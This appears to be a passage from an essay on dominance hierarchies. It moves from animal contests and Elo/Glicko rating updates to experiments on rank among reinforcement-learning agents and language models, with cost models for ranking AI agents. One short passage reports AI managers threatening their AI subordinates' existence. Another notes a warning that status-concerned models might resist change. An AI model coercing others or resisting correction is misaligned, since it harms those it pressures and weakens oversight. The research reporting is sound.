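The assumption that the dominant always fights also matters. If a challenger with a 60% chance of winning attacks over a single prize, the dominant averages −4.4 by fighting and would do better to give way. Its rank is secure only as long as the challenger expects it to fight regardless. When ten prizes are at stake, the dominant should fight unless the challenger's chance of winning is above 80%. If that chance is between 20% and 80%, both animals do better on average by fighting than by giving up the ten prizes.

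### How rating systems handle change

Chess organisations also have to keep rankings up to date, and biologists have borrowed their methods to rank animals. The best known is the Elo system. ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, from the Irish Chess Union, gives the rule for revising a rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The number K is the largest possible change from one game. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's, the expected score is:

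1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D ÷ 400))

Suppose a player rated 1500 improves to a true strength of 1700 and then plays only opponents whose ratings are correct and fixed at 1500. The player now scores 76% on average, but the old rating predicts 50%. With K = 32, the first game raises the rating by about 8 points on average (32 × 0.26). As the rating rises, the predictions improve and the gains shrink. It takes about 17 games to gain half of the missing 200 points, and another 19 to gain half of the rest.

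A smaller K makes the rating steadier but slower to respond. With K = 10, recovering the first 100 points takes about 55 games. An older handbook of FIDE, the international chess federation, estimates that a rating turns over in about 75 games when K is 10 and 30 games when K is 25. Biologists face a similar choice when they decide how often to look for rank changes. Strauss and Shizuka point out that monthly checks can find at most 11 changes per animal in a year, while daily checks can find 364. They warn that researchers who check too often can mistake uncertainty in a relationship for a real change.

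Elo has no way to show that a rating is old. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it a fundamental weakness that the system treats all ratings as equally precise. Glickman's original Glicko system therefore gives each player a rating deviation (RD), which measures the uncertainty of the rating. Games reduce this uncertainty, and time increases it. The paper *glicko boost* gives the formula for the increase in each rating period:

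new RD = √(RD² + c²)

The number c sets how fast uncertainty grows. If the period is a month and c is 35, a player with an RD of 50 who stops playing will have an RD of 131 after a year. After about eight years, the RD reaches the system's maximum of 350. The rating stays the same, but the player's next results will change it more than they would have before the break.

Forgetting in Bonabeau's model pulls all scores back towards equality, whereas Glicko keeps the same estimate of who is better but increases its uncertainty. An animal that learned in this way would still yield to an old rival after a long separation, but would need less evidence to change its mind.

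### Learning that slows down

In Perkes and Laskowski's simulation, animals use Bayes' theorem to estimate their own size, which they assume never changes. Their estimates become more accurate with experience, but each new contest result changes them less. If a real animal learned this way and then became weaker, it would be slow to notice.

The earlier example, in which strong animals win 70% of their fights and weak ones 30%, shows how slowly an animal's estimate of its own strength can change. After 50 fights, a strong animal has about 20 more wins than losses and is almost certain that it is strong. If an injury then makes it weak, it starts to lose 70% of its fights. On average, it needs another 50 fights before its wins and losses are even and it considers itself as likely to be weak as strong.

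The animal would learn much faster if it allowed for change. Suppose it assumes a 2% chance of switching between strong and weak from one fight to the next. Four losses in a row would then make it think it is probably weak, even after a hundred straight wins. But it would sometimes mistake a run of bad luck for a decline in ability.

The simpler rule that Perkes and Laskowski simulated, like Elo with a fixed K, doesn't give new results less weight as contests accumulate. It was less accurate than Bayesian updating in their simulations, but these kept each animal's size constant, which favours Bayesian updating because it assumes constant size. A fair comparison would have to let the animals grow, age or suffer injuries.

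### Deference hides change

All these methods need new results, and deference prevents the fights that would provide them. If a subordinate yields before a fight, the dominant takes the prize whether or not it is still stronger, so its success is almost no evidence of its current fighting ability. Fawcett and Johnstone's strong animals faced the same problem if they stopped fighting after early losses.

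Counting deference as victory would make matters worse. Suppose two animals start with equal Elo ratings, and one yields to the other ten times without a fight. With K = 32, the dominant animal would end up 221 points ahead, with a predicted 78% chance of winning a fight, although the two have never fought. Glicko would have the same problem if it counted these meetings as games. If it left them out, the RD would grow, correctly indicating that the ranking had not been tested for some time.

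This problem affects field data too. In the hyena study, observers recorded a loss whenever an animal made a submissive signal, even if no one had threatened it. These records show who yields to whom, but not whether the subordinate would still lose a fight, so some hyenas may have outgrown their rank without anyone noticing. Strauss and Shizuka add that animals can avoid each other altogether, which leaves no interaction to record.

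An easy, low-risk test can reveal some changes in strength without a fight. Suppose a subordinate thinks there is a 10% chance that it has become the stronger animal and would win 90% of fights, and a 90% chance that it would still win only 10%. Its overall chance of winning is 18%. With ten prizes at stake and the same payoffs as before, a challenge has an average payoff of −1, so the subordinate should yield. If a display could reveal which animal was stronger, the subordinate could challenge only when it had the advantage. The display would be worth up to 3.5 to it, nearly as much as a single prize.

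Displays such as the roaring of red deer stags test ability best when it depends on something an opponent can see or hear, like size. They are less useful when ability depends on skill, willingness to continue or the support of absent allies. A dominant animal in decline also has a reason to avoid the test or to bluff.

Occasional challenges give better evidence, but they bring back some of the fighting that the ranking prevents. One of Chase and Lindquist's groups of four hens traded attacks for about 20 minutes after they met, and then the counterattacks stopped. The counterattacks resumed for a while between 80 and 120 minutes, and twice more on the second day. The lower-ranked hens may have been testing whether the order still held, although the records can't show why they attacked.

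In the Hawk-Dove example, a ranking saves a pair 1.6 units of payoff per meeting, and each fight loses the pair 10. If the subordinate challenges in one meeting out of 20, fights reduce the saving by an average of 0.5 per meeting. If it challenges in 16% of meetings, they cancel the saving entirely. The faster abilities change, the more often animals need to fight to keep the ranking accurate, and the less the ranking saves them.

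Subordinates could need fewer risky fights to discover that a dominant has weakened if they watch others challenge it, because all who see it lose have reason to doubt its strength. But each subordinate does best to let another take the risk of challenging it, so a weakened dominant may go unchallenged for longer than is best for its rivals as a group.

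## Experiments on ranking among AI agents

Software agents compete for files, computing time and money, and negotiating over who goes first takes time. *How Is an Agent Like a Wolf?* (Tomlinson, Blumberg and Rhodes, 2000) suggested that agents could settle such disputes by rank, as wolves do. Each agent would need a record of its relationships with the others, a way to signal those relationships, and goals that bring it into competition. There would be no central list of ranks, so a new agent could work out its own relationships as it joined.

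Tomlinson and colleagues give an example of three agents that use the same files. The designer gives A a priority of 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.7. B and C can use the files at the same time, but neither can share them with A, so it may be more efficient to let the two lower-ranked agents go first as allies. The ranks do not come from past disputes, and they did not test the idea.

### Six agents that learned to yield

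More than twenty years later, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) showed for the first time that a hierarchy can form among agents trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Leimar's simulated animals had also learned this way, but evolution had shaped their learning rules to suit contests, whereas Rachum and colleagues built nothing about rank into their agents.

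They trained groups of six agents, each with its own neural network. In every round the program sorted the six into random pairs, and each pair played Chicken, a close relative of the Hawk-Dove game. The payoffs to an agent were:

| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **Agent plays Dove** | −2 | 0 |

When two Hawks meet in the Hawk-Dove game, one of them wins the prize. In Chicken both lose 10, so no agent ever wins a fight, and an agent gets the prize only when the other yields. The agents saw only a number identifying their opponent, so any effect of earlier results had to be stored in their networks. The algorithm updated the networks after every 512 rounds, by which time each agent had met each of the others about 100 times.

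With these payoffs, playing Hawk is better if the opponent plays Hawk less than 38% of the time, and otherwise Dove is better. So once one agent is a little more aggressive than the other, it tends to learn to attack more, while the other learns to yield. Rachum and colleagues counted a pair as having a dominance relationship if one agent's share of rounds playing Hawk exceeded the other's by more than 55 percentage points.

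Five of the six agents do better with a ranking in this game. If all six played the stable mix of 38% Hawk, each would average −0.77 per round. In a linear hierarchy, the top agent averages 5, the fifth-ranked −0.6 and the last −2. The last agent is worse off, but it still does best to yield.

### Almost always a line

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six agents, which settled into 248 different hierarchies. The most common hierarchies appeared only three times each. Six agents can be ranked in 720 linear orders, and 300 random draws from these would give about 245 different ones. So nothing suggests that any particular agent was more likely than the others to rank first.

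Of the 248 hierarchies, 231 (93%) were linear and 17 contained cycles. If a coin toss had decided each pair, 2.2% would have been linear. Some of the usual explanations for linear hierarchies in animals don't apply here, because the agents did not differ in strength and could not watch each other play.

One possible cause is that a neural network stores everything it learns in the same connections. Learning to attack one opponent can therefore make an agent more likely to attack others, much like a winner effect. Random starting values might also have made some agents slightly more aggressive before they learned anything. Researchers could test both explanations by giving each agent a separate memory for every opponent, all with the same starting values. If either explanation is right, most of the hierarchies should then contain cycles.

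Rachum and colleagues also compared groups of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of hierarchy form in the same way, because the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice. The pattern is also likely in any nearly linear hierarchy, where a cycle usually involves three neighbouring ranks. The top and bottom ranks each belong to only one such set of three, while most of the middle ranks belong to three.

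### Blurring the opponent's identity

To test whether the agents needed to recognise each other, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a share of rounds that ranged from none to all. They trained ten groups at each level. As the share of random numbers rose, the difference in aggression within pairs shrank and the tendency to form a hierarchy weakened.

An agent that knows nothing about its opponent has to treat all opponents alike. With these payoffs, a group of six could still settle into two agents that always play Hawk and four that always play Dove, with none gaining by switching. That would rank each Hawk above each Dove, which covers 8 of the 15 pairs. The two Hawks would clash whenever they met, and the four Doves would have no order among themselves. So a complete ranking requires agents that can tell their opponents apart.

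*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) trained reinforcement learners in a game in which agents either cooperate or defect, and found that showing them their opponent's identity could hinder cooperation. A defector gained as soon as it learned to exploit one partner, whereas a cooperator had to learn to avoid exploitation by several.

### Teaching the order to newcomers

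In another experiment, Rachum and colleagues moved some agents from a group with a settled hierarchy into a new group with untrained agents. Each of these newcomers took the number of a former member, so the experienced agents treated it as they had treated that member. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched the original hierarchy with a median fidelity of 80%. Four agents have six relationships, so typically about five matched, compared with three expected by chance.

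The newcomers could not have copied this order directly, because they never saw the original group or any contest but their own. Their only clue to it was how the two experienced agents treated them. If both attacked a newcomer, it learned to yield to them, and it seems to have also become more likely to yield to other newcomers. The experienced agents acted rather like the trainer fish in the killifish experiments. This is indirect evidence that experience with one opponent affected contests with others, though it can't separate a winner effect from a loser effect.

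### What happens when agents learn faster

Preliminary experiments with higher learning rates produced unstable hierarchies. An agent would seem to settle at one rank for several updates and then move to another. The agents' strength had not changed, so the instability must have come from the learning itself, as it does in Elo ratings with a large K.

The agents in Rachum and colleagues' game were equally strong, so no ranking was more accurate than another. The results therefore can't show whether agents would rank themselves by ability, or notice if a subordinate had become stronger than the agent above it. An experiment could test both by making the stronger agent lose less when two Hawks meet, then changing the agents' strength after the hierarchy has settled.

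The word "hierarchy" has other meanings in research on learning agents. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calls one agent the leader of another if the second agent's actions depend more on the first than the first agent's actions depend on the second. Those agents share a goal and have no disputes that a ranking could settle.

### Titles given to language models

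Most studies of rank among language models assign status in the instructions. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) had two models rate how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

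In some pairs, one model was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Some pairs consisted of two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and others combined it with the older and less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each row below covers about 500 trials:

| Pair and titles | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, first one senior | 24% | 59% |
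| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, equal titles | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (senior) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (junior) | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (junior) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (senior) | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal titles | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, no titles | 76% | 75% |

The titles alone created a gap of 35 percentage points between identical models. When the weaker model had the senior title, the gap almost disappeared. Barkett concludes that the models had some sense of their relative capability, which overrode titles that contradicted it.

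The other results don't fit this explanation well. Without titles, the stronger and the weaker model deferred equally often, so the difference in capability did not produce a hierarchy by itself. The descriptions also gave the partner's credentials but not the name of its model. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo largely ignored titles, since it deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its title. Testing two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with different titles would show whether this is right.

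Both models deferred more in mixed pairs than GPT-4.1 nano did with a copy of itself. This could be because different models disagree more often, and a model can defer only when its rating of a review differs from its partner's.

When Barkett described the partners' credentials and expertise in a pilot study without saying who was in charge, the gap was only 6 points and not statistically significant. The effect was larger when the instructions stated whose judgement took precedence, so the models may have been following instructions. Neither model had won its title, since each trial used fresh copies with no shared past. The two were also not competing for anything, because both could give the same rating.

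### Authority and newer models

Other experiments confirm that a label can change how much influence an agent has. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), agents with authoritative roles held their positions while the others adapted, much as Barkett's senior model did. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of five agents handling clinical cases, in which the third always made the same biased recommendation. The chain made an error every time when the instructions drew attention to the third agent's experience, and no errors when they didn't.

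Larger models often respond less to status. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave models paired roles such as principal and teacher and had one try to persuade the other. With GPT-5, the higher-status speaker succeeded in 18.2% of conversations and the lower-status one in 15.7%. In three smaller models, the difference was about six percentage points.

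Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts. Someone then told it that the estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason. In six of the twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, a challenge from the partner in charge moved the estimate significantly more than one from a colleague of equal rank. GPT-6 Astra barely changed its estimate, regardless of who challenged it.

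A reviewer from another firm, who had no authority over the model, also shifted the average estimate in seven of the twelve settings, so rank was not the only thing that mattered. The client's finance chief had little effect in most settings. Wang concludes that the models distinguished mainly between people with and without a stake in the result. All these challengers were human roles, so the experiment does not show how one AI agent treats another.

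A higher-ranked AI agent may still threaten those below it. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, AI managers supervised AI subordinates. Managers running on models from companies other than Anthropic threatened their subordinates' existence in 89 of 120 conversations, compared with 1 of 60 for managers running on Anthropic's models.

### Groups without assigned ranks

Language models can take on different roles even when nobody assigns ranks. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that some agents in a population of equals came to direct others, but describes this as temporary delegation, not a stable rank. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents on a chat server developed different social positions. The others addressed one agent most often, another started the most exchanges, and a third stayed at the edge of the group. These positions describe who talks to whom, and an agent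 that receives many messages does not necessarily win disputes.

Roles can also change too quickly for a ranking to form. The agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reorganised themselves for each task, and groups of eight used 5,006 different role names. Even groups of 64 formed at most two layers of management.

Groups of language models can form lasting conventions without central direction. A study described in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, found that agents came to use the same names for things by interacting, and that a small committed minority could switch the whole group to a new name. A shared rule about who yields could spread similarly, but a ranking leaves some agents with less, while every agent benefits from using the same name.

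### Contests and memory among language models

Experiments with AI agents have clearly demonstrated only one of the three ways that past contests can settle later ones. Rachum and colleagues' reinforcement learners retained the effects of past encounters with particular opponents and used them to settle later ones. Nobody has directly demonstrated a winner or loser effect in AI agents, or eavesdropping on contests that reveal fighting ability.

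Several studies have had language models play Chicken, including *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) and *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026). *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) adds a version with a larger penalty for collision to see whether models take fewer risks. Researchers can use these games to compare how boldly models play, but to look for a hierarchy they would need to let the same agents meet many times in a group and record who yields to whom. The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) can't show a hierarchy because it ends at the first attack, so the result can't influence a later dispute.

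In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 won 31% of games against a mix of models, compared with 12% for Qwen and 8% for Gemini. The paper attributes this to GPT-5.4's more aggressive style. That style could produce the same ranking even if no model remembered earlier games, so the ranking is not evidence that they did.

Language models can use a record of a particular partner if their instructions include one. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played repeatedly with a numbered partner and saw the results of recent rounds. A longer record made them less cooperative. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 kept more detailed records while playing repeated games of Avalon, in which some players have secret roles and try to make the group's missions fail. After each game, every agent assessed its own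 play and wrote observations about each of the others. In the next game, it received its last three self-assessments and all its observations.

These notes concern trust and skill at deception more than fighting ability, but experimenters can edit them more selectively than they can edit an animal's memory. To look for a winner effect, they could delete an agent's notes on other players, leave its self-assessments and match it with a stranger. To isolate the effect of its memory of particular opponents, they could delete the self-assessments instead.

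*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) came close to testing for winner and loser effects. After each debate, the researchers told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, which rules out self-selection. But the agents then answered questions about their conduct instead of facing a new opponent. A second debate would have shown whether the announced result changed their chances of winning.

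The research most like eavesdropping is about cooperation. *SODE* (2026) shows a language model a stranger's public score and a short history of its behaviour, then measures whether the model cooperates more with strangers with good reputations. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), reputations spread by gossip. In both, agents learn about others they haven't met, but a reputation for helping others doesn't show who would win a fight.

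A closer test would let one agent read the record of a game of Chicken between two others and then play against each of them. A second agent would read an unrelated record before playing the same two, as a control like the opaque partition in the fish experiments. If the first agent yielded more to the player that had held out, and the second agent did not, the first would have learned this from the record.

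## Could settled rankings spare AI agents conflict?

Two AI agents are in a contest when both try to get something that only one can have. They might bid for the same hour on a computing cluster, or try to save different versions of the same file. Agents negotiating for two companies might both hold out for better terms until the deadline passes. None of this causes injuries, but it wastes computing time, destroys finished work and loses deals that would have benefited both sides.

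A ranking can prevent a fight only if the loser would be hurt badly enough compared with the value of the prize. If an hour of computing is worth $5 to an agent and losing an argument over it costs 50 cents, the agent gains on average by arguing when its chance of winning is above 9%, so only a very weak agent would yield. In the earlier examples, where V = 4 and C = 10, an agent should yield unless its chance of winning is above 71%.

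Where fights are expensive, the argument for ranking AI agents has six premises:

1. The same agents meet often enough to make up for the fights that establish the ranking.
2. Agents can recognise each other despite copying, renaming and updates.
3. Past results predict later ones across different tasks, and strength does not run in cycles.
4. Abilities change slowly compared with how often the agents meet.
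5. A lower-ranked agent does better by yielding than by fighting, leaving or joining a coalition.
6. A public record of results prevents more fights than it provokes.

Nobody has tested this argument as a whole. The agents that Rachum and colleagues trained kept the same numbers, never changed in strength and could not leave, so several of its premises were true by design. For agents in ordinary use, the argument is mostly inferred from animals and mathematical models.

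### Meeting often enough

An agent that starts up for one task and shuts down afterwards may never meet the same opponent twice. In the Hawk-Dove example, a pair must meet six more times after its first fight before a ranking makes the pair better off. A population of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs, and most pairs might never meet that often.

One solution is to rank model versions instead of individual agents. Twenty versions form only 190 pairs. If all copies of a version share one record, a single fight between copies of two versions can settle disputes for thousands of others.

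But a ranking of versions can't settle a dispute between two copies of the same version, so those disputes need another rule. Suppose half of all agents run one version, 30% run another and 20% run a third. If agents meet at random, 38% of disputes (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) are between copies of the same version. Copies can also differ in strength if one has a larger computing budget or better tools, so a win by one copy is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

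### Knowing the opponent

An agent can change its name more easily than a hen can disguise the head and neck by which other hens recognize it. In the Hawk-Dove example, an agent at the bottom of a ranking gets 0 per meeting, while an unknown agent averages 1.2. So over 100 meetings, a new name is worth 120 units to the lowest agent, as much as 30 prizes. A high-ranked name is worth even more to anyone who can steal or rent it. Rachum and colleagues' newcomers got a rank they had not earned just by having a familiar number.

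If every new name starts at the bottom, as male hyenas do when they join a group, an agent gains nothing by changing its name. But a strong newcomer then has to fight its way up, and new models arrive often. An administrator could instead charge a fee for each new name, but the fee would have to exceed 120 units in this example, and a fee that high would also keep out honest newcomers.

Digital signatures show that two messages came from holders of the same key, but not that the same model wrote both. An owner can replace the model behind a key overnight, which makes old results a poor guide to how the agent will do in its next contest. To keep the ranking accurate, someone with access to the agent would have to certify its version, tools and budget.

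### One ranking for every task

The strongest model at one task is often not the strongest at another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower one for software engineering (164 to 167). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a benchmark covering 11 fields but did badly at software engineering.

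Separate rankings for each field would deal with simple reversals. With 20 versions and 11 fields, there would be 2,090 relationships to settle instead of 190. But a dispute that depends on several skills can still produce a cycle. Suppose three agents rank as follows:

| Field | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Law | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

If the agent that is better in two of the three fields wins each dispute, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three agents then have no overall order, even though each field has a clear one.

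AI systems can also form cycles within a single game. Researchers trained a Go program to exploit a blind spot in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The new program beat KataGo reliably but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Such cycles may be more common when developers train agents to beat particular rivals. The cycles among Rachum and colleagues' agents don't support this, because those agents were equally strong.

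A group could agree on an order even if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, since a convention can prevent fights without being accurate. But some agent would then rank below an opponent it could usually beat, and would have a reason to challenge that opponent.

### How fast the order changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier type of model, which did not reason at length before answering. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every 53 days, and the leading developer changed five times.

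In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, one ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points higher. That score was at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend implied for that week, and five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Yet about a week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found the two models roughly level.

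These scores are only a rough guide to who would win a dispute. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance in real work, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. A dispute can also depend on things that no benchmark covers, such as which agent has permission to change a file, and a weaker model can outbid a stronger one if it has a larger budget.

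The index can still help to estimate how often a ranking would need retesting. Assume that strength in disputes changes about as often as the lead on the index. Five changes of leading developer in 635 days is one every 127 days on average. If two rivals change places at random at that rate, the chance that they have not done so after t days is:

e^(−t ÷ 127)

This chance falls below 90% after 13 days, so a group that wants to be at least 90% sure of the order would have to retest it about every two weeks. If rivals changed places as often as models set new records, the group would have to retest every five or six days. Other pairs may change places faster or more slowly than the leaders.

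Whether two weeks between tests is too short depends on how often the agents meet. Suppose they retest the order by fighting, and that each fight loses the pair 10 units while each ranked meeting saves 1.6. The pair comes out ahead if they meet more than about six times between tests, or about once every two days. If they meet 100 times a day, the tests use up less than 1% of the saving.

Two negotiating agents that meet once a month, by contrast, would need six months to make up for their first fight, and there is only a 24% chance that they would keep their places that long. So rapid progress in AI rules out rankings between agents that rarely meet, but not between agents that meet many times a day. This conclusion is based on the assumed payoffs, not on experiments.

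### Why a lower-ranked agent would yield

Frequent meetings also make challenges more attractive. If one victory secures the next 100 prizes, a subordinate should attack when its chance of winning is above 2.4%. For 1,000 prizes, the threshold drops to 0.25%. Agents that meet thousands of times would therefore have almost no reason to accept a low rank.

The remedy is to let only scheduled tests change the ranking. An agent that attacks between tests can then win one prize at most, and the threshold returns to 71%. But every agent would have to ignore the results of all other fights, and an agent that has just lost to a lower-ranked one may be reluctant to challenge it again.

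An AI agent can often leave a hierarchy more easily than a caged hen can. A subordinate gets a payoff of 0 for yielding, so its owner does better to move it anywhere that offers more, such as another computing provider. The subordinate has less reason to leave if the prize is a file or a machine that it can use once the other agent has finished, because it only has to wait, whereas it gets nothing if the prize is a contract.

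Weaker agents could also join forces. Suppose two of them split the prize and any loss equally, so that each gets 2 if they win and loses 5 if they don't. They should attack if their chance of winning is above 71%. That is the same threshold as for one agent, so a coalition helps only if it makes them more likely to win. Improving their chances may not be difficult for software agents, because an owner with enough money can start more copies of the same agent.

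Designers could also instruct agents to defer, which seemed to have some effect in Barkett's experiment. But an owner whose agent keeps losing contracts has good reason to change its instructions, so in the long run deference depends on whether yielding benefits the owner.

### When results are public

A public record would let agents defer to opponents they have never met, but it would also make each win more valuable, as in Johnstone's model, where eavesdropping doubled the number of fights. Every agent with access to a shared log could learn of a dispute, whereas only animals that happen to be nearby can witness a fight.

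Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's model, in which wins are evidence of strength, gives the opposite result, and it isn't clear which of the two models better describes AI agents. Wins should be stronger evidence when agents differ greatly in strength, and weaker evidence at the top of the rankings, where several AI models have almost the same score.

Publishing only the results of scheduled tests would avoid the problem in Johnstone's model, because an agent could not gain reputation by starting a fight. However, its developer would have a reason to train it for the tests.

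With scheduled tests and published ratings, the ranking would be a priority list that someone administers rather than a result of disputes between the agents. There is some evidence that such a list can work. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment in which designers gave learning agents relationships resembling dominance, and both members of each pair became more cooperative.

### Keeping a ranking up to date

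The simplest precaution is to attach each rating to one version of a model. If a new version inherits its predecessor's rating, it may rank far too low. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 166 in October, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September. If the new version starts with no rating, it has to establish every relationship again. A compromise is to let it inherit the rating but treat that rating as very uncertain, so the first few tests can change it a lot.

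Even the rating of an unchanged version can move. Lee listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, but Mantell and Stewart listed it at 169, presumably because Epoch had more benchmark results by then. The change was larger than the gap between the top two models in either list.

An expiry date would stop agents from relying on old ratings. For example, the ranking could lapse after 13 days, and the agents would use another rule until the next test. But a large lead should stay reliable for longer than a small one, so a fixed expiry date wouldn't suit every pair of agents.

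Glicko's growing uncertainty handles this better. Suppose each agent's score has a standard error of 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's intervals for recent models imply. Suppose also that each agent's ability drifts at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points after one month. After t months, the chance that the leader is still ahead is:

Φ(lead ÷ √(8 + 8t))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. If agents follow the ranking only while this chance is at least 80%, the result depends strongly on the size of the lead:

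| Lead at the last test | Chance that the leader is really ahead | How long agents follow the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 96% | 3.4 months |
| 3 points | 86% | 18 days |
| 1 point | 64% | Not at all |

Tests can be fairly cheap when agents differ clearly. A tester needs 47 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting that one agent wins 70% of them rather than 50%. GPT-6 Astra costs $7.09 per task at its highest effort setting, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). If each contest cost the same as one of those tasks, a test would cost about $330 per agent, or $9,000 a year if repeated every 13 days. If the better agent wins only 55% of contests, the tester needs almost 800, which would raise the cost per agent to about $5,600 per test and $155,000 a year.

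It makes little sense to do that much testing to rank two nearly equal agents. Either order would be about as accurate as the other, so the agents could take turns instead, and the testers could concentrate on pairs where one agent may have become much stronger.

Tests that take few resources are useful only if they resemble the disputes they replace. Hong found that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. A test of negotiation or persistence would also reveal how an agent behaves under pressure, which a rival could study and exploit.

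### What a ranking costs

Under a ranking, the stronger agent gets the prize, even if the other needs it more or has a better right to it. Suppose the prize's value to each agent is between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely. If need is unrelated to strength, giving the prize to the higher-ranked agent produces 4 on average, no better than a coin toss. Giving it to the agent that needs it more produces 5.33 on average. The difference of 1.33 is nearly as much as the 1.6 that a ranking saves by preventing fights.

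Early winners could also become hard to displace. An agent that wins computing time can use it to run more copies of itself or practise for the next test, which can turn a lucky win into a real advantage. Barkett warns that status patterns could spread faster among language models than among people, because models interact in many places at once, and that models concerned with status might resist changes that threaten it. Barkett's experiment did not test either possibility.

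If everyone expects a ranking to last, agents will also fight harder to come first. Suppose the winner of one contest will take the next 100 prizes, which are worth 400 in total. Two equally strong agents can spend as much as they like on winning, and neither gets its spending back. Economists call this an all-pay auction. In equilibrium, the agents spend 400 between them on average, which cancels out the full value of the prizes. Without a ranking, the ordinary Hawk-Dove mix would have given them 240. Frequent retests reduce the incentive to fight because each win secures fewer prizes.

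### Turns, lotteries and arbitration

Other rules can also prevent fights. Rachum and colleagues note that researchers have already tried voting, auctions, reputation systems and bargaining with learning agents. With the payoffs above, and two agents whose needs vary in the same way, the simplest alternatives compare as follows:

| Rule | Higher-ranked or first agent | Other agent | Total per meeting |
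|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (ordinary Hawk-Dove mix) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Ranking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Turns or a lottery | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Arbitration by need | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33, minus the arbitrator's fee |

The first row assumes that an agent doesn't attack more readily when it needs the prize more. On these figures, turns and lotteries save as much as a ranking but do not leave one agent with nothing. They also stay fair when abilities change, so nobody has to test the agents again. Two agents taking turns need to remember only who went last, while a lottery requires no memory but works only if both agents trust the draw.

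Arbitration is better than a lottery if it costs less than 1.33 per dispute, which is a third of the prize's average value. An arbitrator can also consider who has a right to the file, for example because they created it. But both agents have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and an AI arbitrator might favour an agent with an impressive title. An auction gives agents less reason to exaggerate because the winner pays, but it favours owners with more money.

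An owner can easily cheat a system of turns or lotteries by entering extra agents. Entering three against a rival's one gets the owner three-quarters of the turns. Extra agents don't help in the same way in a ranking by strength, since three weak agents are still weak unless they fight together.

A ranking also has an advantage over taking turns when one agent is much stronger and nobody enforces the rules. If the stronger agent has an 80% chance of winning, it gains 1.2 on average by attacking on the weaker agent's turn, even if the weaker agent fights back. The weaker agent would lose 7.2 on average by fighting, so it does better to yield, and turn-taking becomes a ranking. Without enforcement, turn-taking lasts only while neither agent has more than a 71% chance of winning.

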